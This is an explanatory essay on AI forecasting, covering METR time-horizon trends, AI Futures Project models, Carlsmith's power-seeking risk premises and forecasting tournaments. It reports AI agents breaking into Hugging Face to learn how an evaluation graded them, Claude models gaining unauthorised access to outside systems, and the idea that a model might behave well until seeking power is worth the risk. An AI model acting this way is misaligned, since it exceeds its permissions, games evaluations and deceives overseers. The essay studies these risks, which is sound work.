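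The authors had doubted the argument from infinite horizons in April 2025. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person, so if success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite. titotal rejected the argument because an AI that could reliably do what takes a person a thousand years would already be extremely powerful, which gave no reason to expect horizons to become infinite. Even if the authors are right about where the curve ends, that doesn't determine its shape over the next five years. Lifland's own intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks or months, and that the model's curve accelerated too much before then.

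titotal also wants a model to have strong empirical or theoretical support before anyone bases life decisions on it, and prefers plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answer that people choosing a career have to assume something about AGI anyway, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

### Whether the data can settle the shape

A later statistical analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested the shapes more formally. It treats AI systems like students and tasks like exam questions, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty. Four shapes for the growth of ability fit the measurements about equally well, but give different average dates for reaching a given 50% horizon:

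| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three shapes give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon, and two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon, which the AI Futures Project has used for full coding automation. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Fitting it barely moved the probabilities for that date from the prior, because the likelihood ratios between the possible dates were all close to 1.

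The data do constrain the doubling time, which is about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) if growth is exponential. The fit also ruled out power laws in which growth slows. One of METR's researchers suggested that measurements going back to 2019 would favour an exponential or something slightly faster. When the analysis added those measurements, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though none captured a visible kink in 2024. The early points help only if the systems of 2019 and 2026 belong to the same trend, which a statistical fit can't establish.

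### How much modelling choices change a horizon

The horizons themselves also depend on how METR analyses its results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. It then tested several other reasonable choices:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of the best systems |
|---|---|
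| A different sample of tasks | Up to about double or half |
| Another curve for success against task length | Up to 35% lower |
| Only tasks that are not public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |

Oddly, if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Its few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks. The drop on private tasks mostly reflects very high scores on a handful of public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, so the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

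The dispute about 80% horizons is larger. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. The two models differ in how they handle tasks that lack human completion times, and the statistician estimates that only about five of the 30 longest tasks have such times.

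These errors matter less to a forecast than they seem to. If horizons double every four months, a twofold error moves the date by four months, and a tenfold error by 13. An error that affects only the newest systems is more serious because it changes the trend's slope. Suppose METR measured one system's horizon correctly, but the true horizon of its successor a year later is 40% lower than measured. A true doubling time of 5.3 months would then look like four months, and a forecast of when horizons will have doubled ten more times would be more than a year too early.

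METR is also running out of long tasks. None of its tasks takes people more than 30 hours, while the horizons in these forecasts run from a month to more than a century. Longer tasks cost more to build, and METR has to pay people for more hours of work on them. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried in December 2025 that METR would have to stop by 2027, just when the shape of the curve might become visible. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists version 1.1 of the measure, which has a larger set of tasks, as current. METR warns there that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity.

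### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the "automated coder", which could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments, until it matches the best human researchers. The third covers what happens once AI does all the research on AI software, up to the limits of intelligence.

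In its first stage, the model converts METR's time horizon trend into a relation between horizon and effective compute, then extends that relation to the horizon at which coding would be fully automated. The model therefore uses benchmarks to estimate the quantity that Cotra estimated from the brain. It also allows growth in compute and staff to slow, and AI to speed up research as it automates more coding.

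The first stage is very sensitive to three inputs: the current doubling time, the horizon needed for an automated coder, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings, changing from accelerating to exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also setting the doubling time to roughly four months, the pace seen since companies expanded reinforcement learning, moves the date to 2030. METR researcher Thomas Kwa found that changing only how the difficulty of successive doublings changes could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

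All three are hard to determine. The doubling time comes from data, but the estimate depends on which years are included. The required horizon is a guess, and Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether a one-month horizon would be enough or 100 years would be needed. The two are ten doublings apart, or more than three years of exponential growth at the current pace.

The authors say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. They put the overall delay in the median for full coding automation at three to five years. With Lifland's median settings and accelerating growth, the earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. They divide the five years roughly as follows:

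| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| A smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computation that experiments need | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

Only the last row includes new measurements of AI systems. 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected, which accounts for 0.6 of the five years. The largest row comes from recognising that software improvements get harder to find and from assuming that AI helps less along the way, partly as a result of fixing the bug.

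The forecasters then adjusted the model's output using their own judgement. Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, because a similar adjustment to the earlier model had proved right. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but assigned more probability to very early and very late dates.

### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to support a precise estimate of acceleration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It starts from the fraction f of AI research that AI can automate:

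f = 1/(1 + (E/CS)^v)

C is computation, S is software efficiency, and their product is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. People do only the work that AI can't, so automating half the work doubles their output, and automating 99% multiplies it a hundredfold. This extra labour and more computation improve the software, which further raises f, the share of work that AI can automate.

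To be cautious, Kwa assumed that AI never automates all of the research and that faster work on one task can't make up for slow work on another. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

The model avoids the dispute about horizons, but its result depends on a similar judgement about how capability becomes automation. Kwa allows 1/v to range from 1.5 to 4.2. If AI could automate 40% of the research in January 2026, reaching 99% would take about 1,800 times more effective compute at the low end and 1.3 billion times more at the high end. At Kwa's starting growth rates, which together increase effective compute 13-fold a year, that would take about three years at the low end and eight at the high end. These estimates leave out the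 feedback from automation and the slower growth in computation that Kwa expects later. Kwa likewise finds in a sensitivity analysis that 1/v and the rate at which software improvements get harder matter most.

Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the project. He thinks he can't usefully test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. One commenter found the model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Its agreement with more complex models shows that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't depend on accelerating horizons. The agreement is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took many of the inputs from other forecasters' models.

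### The 2026 updates

Three months after releasing its model, the group moved its forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons were a mixture:

| Source | Change |
|---|---|
| New data | Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
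| Changed measurement | The switch to version 1.1 of METR's horizons, which shows a faster trend |
| Changed judgement | Kokotajlo cut the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one |
| All three | The current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) |

The group did not publish the size of each effect, but a simple calculation can estimate them roughly. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, cutting the first doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings a three-year horizon 12 months closer. Lowering the requirement to one year then brings the date only two or three months closer still. Lifland did not lower the requirement, yet his forecast moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, which also suggests that the doubling time accounted for most of the change. The forecasts moved much more in response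 to data than they had in December, though some of the movement came from METR's new version and from a fresh look at old results.

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate when coding will be fully automated. It had come to think the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", mainly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or how fast growth accelerates. One new method uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI.

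In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Time to an automated coder |
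|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 months |

The end point makes little difference here, unlike in forecasts based on horizons. The current uplift matters much more, and the evidence for it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. Companies can measure uplift better with controlled trials, whereas nobody can test whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or 100.

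For revenue, the group fitted an exponential curve relating a company's revenue to a general index of AI capability, then guessed how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group assumed that growth would soon slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. That assumption and the weights they gave the three methods were judgements.

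This new evidence made the forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since he chose the inputs before seeing the dates they produced. But he chose all of them himself, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured what it already believed. The three methods also track the same AI systems, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence.

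The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation would no longer count as evidence against them.

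## What estimates of AI catastrophe rest on

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so forecasters can't extrapolate from past ones the way they can from measurements of AI capability. The most detailed risk estimates come from breaking the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. A simpler approach starts from the fact that people have used AI for years without a catastrophe.

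### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of the first kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He estimates how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

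Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last two columns show the effect of moving the first five probabilities by ten percentage points.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
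| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12% |

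Few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% for premise 3, and changing that number alone raises the total only to 6.4%. But raising five of the premises by ten percentage points each more than doubles the original total. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but small changes to several premises would have been enough to produce it.

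When Carlsmith tested his estimate with low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts such forecasting as an academic activity but argues against using the numbers in policy.

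### Whether splitting a claim lowers the answer

Yudkowsky has argued that breaking a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses several ways this underestimate could arise.

People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each step added to an argument lowers the overall probability they give it. Someone who never goes above 95% on any step can't give a six-step argument more than 74%. If they split the same argument into 20 steps, the limit would be 36%.

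People may also underestimate the chance of later steps because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, is equally likely to be hard or easy. Suppose also that a catastrophe requires three failures, each with an 80% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each failure has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances together gives 9%. The correct answer is 26%, because once one failure has happened, alignment is probably hard. The second failure then has a 72% chance, and if it happens too, the third has a 79% chance.

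Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower limit on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

He answers the general criticism by saying that a short argument can hide steps that have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't show another method is better. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Versions about how we might avoid a catastrophe gave a 95% chance of avoiding one. He admits that these checks are weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make all his numbers consistent.

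The example with three failures supports Carlsmith on one point, since multiplying the steps gives the right answer if the conditional probabilities are right. He made some allowance for the dependence between steps, saying that very damaging failures become much more likely once we assume that safe systems are much harder to build and that people have strong reasons to build powerful ones. It's hard to know whether he allowed for it enough.

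How we describe the steps matters more when we know very little. If we give each step a 50% chance out of ignorance, the risk is 1.6% when catastrophe takes six steps and 98.4% when survival takes six. Giving every step a 50% chance is therefore no more neutral than Laplace's rule, whose early forecasts depended on the length of a trial. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity is safe if any one of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that because of how the layers relate to each other, even someone with no opinion about them should put the risk higher than it first appears.

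Some people start from the opposite default. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) with anything like current methods. But their case is also a series of claims, including that such an AI is very likely to pursue goals and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. They assign much higher probabilities than Carlsmith does. If we assume his first two premises, his estimates for the rest give a 10% chance of catastrophe, and raising the next three to 90% makes it 69%. So this disagreement is less about the number of steps than about how difficult alignment is.

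### Replacing each number with a distribution

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates kept Carlsmith's structure but gave each premise a range of possible values. Bates surveyed people interested in AI risk and repeatedly drew values for the premises from their answers. The resulting best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%. Bates also concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

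A smaller example shows why the typical result is so low. Suppose catastrophe takes four steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. That makes 16 equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 | 7.3% |
| Four | 1 | 66% |

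The risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations, and the median is 0.81%. But the mean is 6.25%, and about two thirds of it comes from the single combination in which every step is likely. Because the risk is the product of the steps' probabilities, it is large only when all of them are large, so a few high-risk combinations can account for most of the mean.

The main objection is that the mean gives the probability of a catastrophe. If we don't know which of the 16 combinations is real, catastrophe has a 6.25% chance, and the median only describes which levels of risk are common. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives less influence to the high-risk cases. One reader defended this kind of average as a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, but that doesn't justify using it across possible worlds, because high-risk worlds contribute to the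 total risk in proportion to how likely they are.

The result also depends on the premises varying independently. If the four steps in the example share a cause, so that either all are at 90% or all are at 10%, the mean risk rises to 33%. Survey answers could easily be linked this way, because someone who thinks alignment is hard will probably also expect more damage from failures. Drawing each premise's probability from a different person breaks that link. Carlsmith had also tried sampling from ranges, and noted that it missed some correlations.

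Another reader argued that doubts about the structure would probably raise the estimate substantially. For example, giving 90% weight to Bates's 1.6% and 10% to a model that puts the risk at 50% yields 6.4%, four times the original figure. Bates agreed that the essay had treated the structure as fixed and that doubts about it would add to the overall uncertainty.

Bates's method is more useful for deciding what to study. If the risk is tiny in most plausible worlds and very high in a few, learning which kind we live in could change what we should do far more than refining the average would. Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding this out.

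### Adding a clock to the model

In a companion essay, Bates held the probabilities of the steps at their average values and changed the model's structure instead. Carlsmith's version estimates the probability that every step to catastrophe happens, but leaves out the possibility that something else happens first. In Bates's version, a complete solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war, can happen before an AI catastrophe does.

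The survey's median date was between 2054 and 2057 for an AI catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. If we use only the medians, the solution always comes slightly too late. But about a fifth of the answers had alignment solved first, and Bates ran thousands of simulations with different dates. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, because something else came first in nearly a third of the cases that would have ended in an AI catastrophe.

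This shows that a model's structure can matter as much as its inputs. The direction of the change is less informative, because Bates added only things that could prevent an AI catastrophe or happen before it, so the estimate could only go down. Adding other routes to catastrophe would have raised it. For example, two independent routes with a 9.8% risk each would give a total risk of 18.6%.

The new model may also double-count the chance that researchers solve alignment in time, because people in the survey may already have allowed for it when they estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Bates points out other weaknesses in the model, such as treating alignment as a single event that reduces the risk to zero. Some of the probability also moved to other disasters, so humanity's overall prospects improved less than the figures suggest.

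Adding dates to a risk model makes its estimate depend on AI timelines. In Bates's model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to solve alignment. Many forecasters now expect AGI earlier than they did in 2022, and using those earlier dates would reverse some of the drop from 9.8% to 6.7%.

### Reasoning from years without catastrophe

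We could ignore the steps and apply Laplace's rule to the record so far, with a catastrophe as the "success". People have used chatbots on a mass scale for four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, without a catastrophe. The rule gives a chance of 1/(4 + 2), or 1/6, of one next year. If we count the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop instead, the chance is 1/72. If we count every conversation with a chatbot as a trial, the chance that the next conversation causes a catastrophe is almost zero, because there have already been many billions of them.

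The last figure is tiny because it is the chance of a catastrophe in only the next conversation, and there will be billions more next year. If next year has a quarter as many conversations as the past four years combined, the rule gives a chance of about 1/5 for the whole year, slightly higher than the figure from counting years.

Applied to the period from 2027 to 2100, Laplace's rule gives a 51% chance of AI catastrophe if the count starts in 1956 and 94% if it starts in 2022. As with AGI, the rule's initial probability is far too high. If we instead start with an annual risk of 1/1000 and one virtual success, four years without a catastrophe lower that risk only to 1/1004. None of these figures is a sensible estimate of the risk.

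A safe record is even weaker evidence if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability, since systems below that level will be safe whether or not later ones are. More years of safe use of the same systems would not strengthen the evidence about later ones.

Safely reaching new levels of capability provides some evidence about risk. Suppose developers will build AI at ten successive levels, with a 50% chance that no level is dangerous. Otherwise, the danger begins at one of the ten levels, each equally likely, and reaching that level causes a catastrophe. At the start, the overall risk is 50% and the risk from the first level is 5%. After four safe levels, the overall risk has fallen to 37.5%, but the risk from the next level has risen to 6.25%. People who look at the overall risk and people who look at the next level could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

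Companies use a version of this reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, unnoticed misalignment unlikely in its current ones. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the misalignment of Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described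 their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If the models have been safe mainly because they couldn't do much harm, their record is weak evidence about how safe more capable ones will be, and models are improving quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that kind of risk.

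### Why nobody could record an extinction

Another problem with using the record to estimate extinction risk is that anyone who checks it will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. If AI had killed everyone in 2025, nobody would be estimating the odds in 2026. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence at all about the risk.

That conclusion is too strong for the past four years. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of many expert marksmen who all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but still has good reason to think that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people alive in 2022 could have died since then, and their survival was less probable if the risk was high. The selection effect matters more when a danger would have prevented observers from ever existing, though even then it made little difference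 to most of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits on the risk of natural extinction.

Four years of survival is only weak evidence against an annual extinction risk as high as 1%, because humanity would have had a 96% chance of surviving that long anyway. Smaller accidents are more informative because people survive to observe them. If smaller accidents usually come before very large ones, we can learn from how often they happen and how people respond.

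### What current behaviour can show about each premise

Evidence from current AI systems bears most directly on whether powerful planning systems are possible and whether people have reasons to build them (premises 1 and 2). Researchers can measure what AI agents do, and companies can see how much customers pay for them. However, raising the probability of both premises to 100% only increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 9.9%. Earlier arrival of these systems could raise the probabilities of the later premises by leaving less time for work on alignment, but that requires a separate argument. Anyone who accepts the first two premises and still has an estimate far from 10% must disagree with Carlsmith about at least one of the other four.

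Good behaviour by AI systems is weak evidence on whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (premise 3). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well until seeking power was worth the risk of getting caught. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

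Suppose a model has a 99% chance of passing a set of tests if premise 3 is false and a 90% chance if it is true. Passing would lower Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the premise only to 38%, while failing would raise it to 87%. Good behaviour would be stronger evidence if a deceptive model were less likely to pass the tests.

The kind of bad behaviour that tests find also matters. Carlsmith combines having the wrong goals and seeking power in a single premise, but *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats them as separate claims. In the incident that drew the most attention in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This is evidence that agents will go to great lengths for an unintended goal, but weaker evidence that they would seek power over people in general, since getting the grading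 information may have been their only goal.

The same incidents bear on whether deployed systems will cause enormous damage (premise 4), though none came close to Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The incidents provide little evidence about alignment if a well-aligned model would probably have done the same under those instructions, but much more if it would have noticed that the targets were real and stopped.

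Anthropic's figures raise the reference class problem again. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found those three, a fourth that Anthropic had already identified, and no others of similar severity. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, but Claude may have had no opportunity to break into anything in many of the extra transcripts.

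In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that AI safety researchers have largely seen the year's incidents as a crisis for alignment. They place their view between that of safety researchers and that of the cybersecurity community. Because these groups are looking at the same events, much of their disagreement is about how likely such events would be if alignment were going well.

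Rare failures are especially hard to assess from typical behaviour. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gives a probability of about 90% that today's AI systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment would exceed 10% even if that remained true of every future system. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, although rare failures could make such systems more likely. Ordinary testing can't settle this disagreement, because a test with a thousand cases would almost certainly miss a bad failure that occurs once in ten million uses. That failure would still occur about 100 times in a billion uses.

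Whether failures would grow until people lost control (premise 5) depends partly on how people respond to warnings. Carlsmith expected warnings to come before the largest failures, and thought they could lead to recalls, new laws and better safety standards. Cotra notes that after the 2026 incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. This is modest evidence that developers correct problems when they see them. It doesn't show whether they could contain a system capable of resisting correction, because current systems have been too weak to test this.

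Model behaviour is least informative about whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe (premise 6), which is partly a question about values. evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want. Someone who agreed might lower Carlsmith's 95%, because AI systems with good values could still create a good future. But the premise is about systems that took power because their objectives were flawed, so a well-behaved model may be a poor guide to how they would use it.

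## How forecasters' estimates have moved since 2022

Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should change a forecast, but people may change theirs by more or less than that. Since 2022, several organisations have asked forecasters the same questions more than once, so we can see how much the estimates have changed. Expected dates for AGI have moved by a decade or more, but estimates of catastrophic risk have moved much less, even when people were paid to persuade each other.

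### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

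Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and a forecast about 2100 pays out too late to motivate anyone. The organisers instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. These were the median estimates, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

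| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts put the odds of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%. That range leaves out seven people who answered exactly zero, an estimate that no evidence can change under Bayes' rule.

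The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Their priors may have been too far apart for argument to matter, but comments below the announcement suggest that they may not have exchanged much evidence. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. Another wondered whether being on a team had made people stubborn.

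People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This may be partly because AI could make those other dangers worse. But the pattern also fits with people having different views of how fragile civilisation is in general, and a debate about AI wouldn't change those views much.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

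By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
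| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column contains likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Their product is about 65, but multiplying them is only valid if the four results are independent. All four came from the same few years of progress in language models, so a ratio nearer 4 is more reasonable.

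The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

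Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

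### Choosing whom to trust

In the tournament, the people who were right about the near future didn't agree about the long-term risks. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers.

The scores therefore give us little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose we used the AI results to weight the two estimates anyway. Equal weight on the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.7%. A likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the experts raises this to 2.5%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to just under 3%. The weighted average can't exceed 3%, the higher of the two estimates.

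One reason for the lack of correlation is that the participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed about 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes do little to show which group is right about anything else. The 38 questions also covered many subjects besides AI, and someone could have scored well overall while being wrong about AI.

Forecasters with excellent records also disagree. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe comes before very capable AI. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. A takeover might not kill that many people, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Samotsvety's members know more about AI than most superforecasters, and are also more likely to have joined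 because they already thought AI was important.

Short-term accuracy has not distinguished people with different timelines either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews an earlier survey and finds that its participants were about right on AI benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

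### How far timelines have moved

The dates of 2047 and 2116 for human-level AI come from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The final paper came out in 2025, but the researchers answered in the autumn of 2023, so their forecasts are now three years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the answers with those from a similar survey in 2022. The table adds some other forecasts that have changed:

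| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, machines better at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI researchers, machines better at every occupation | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
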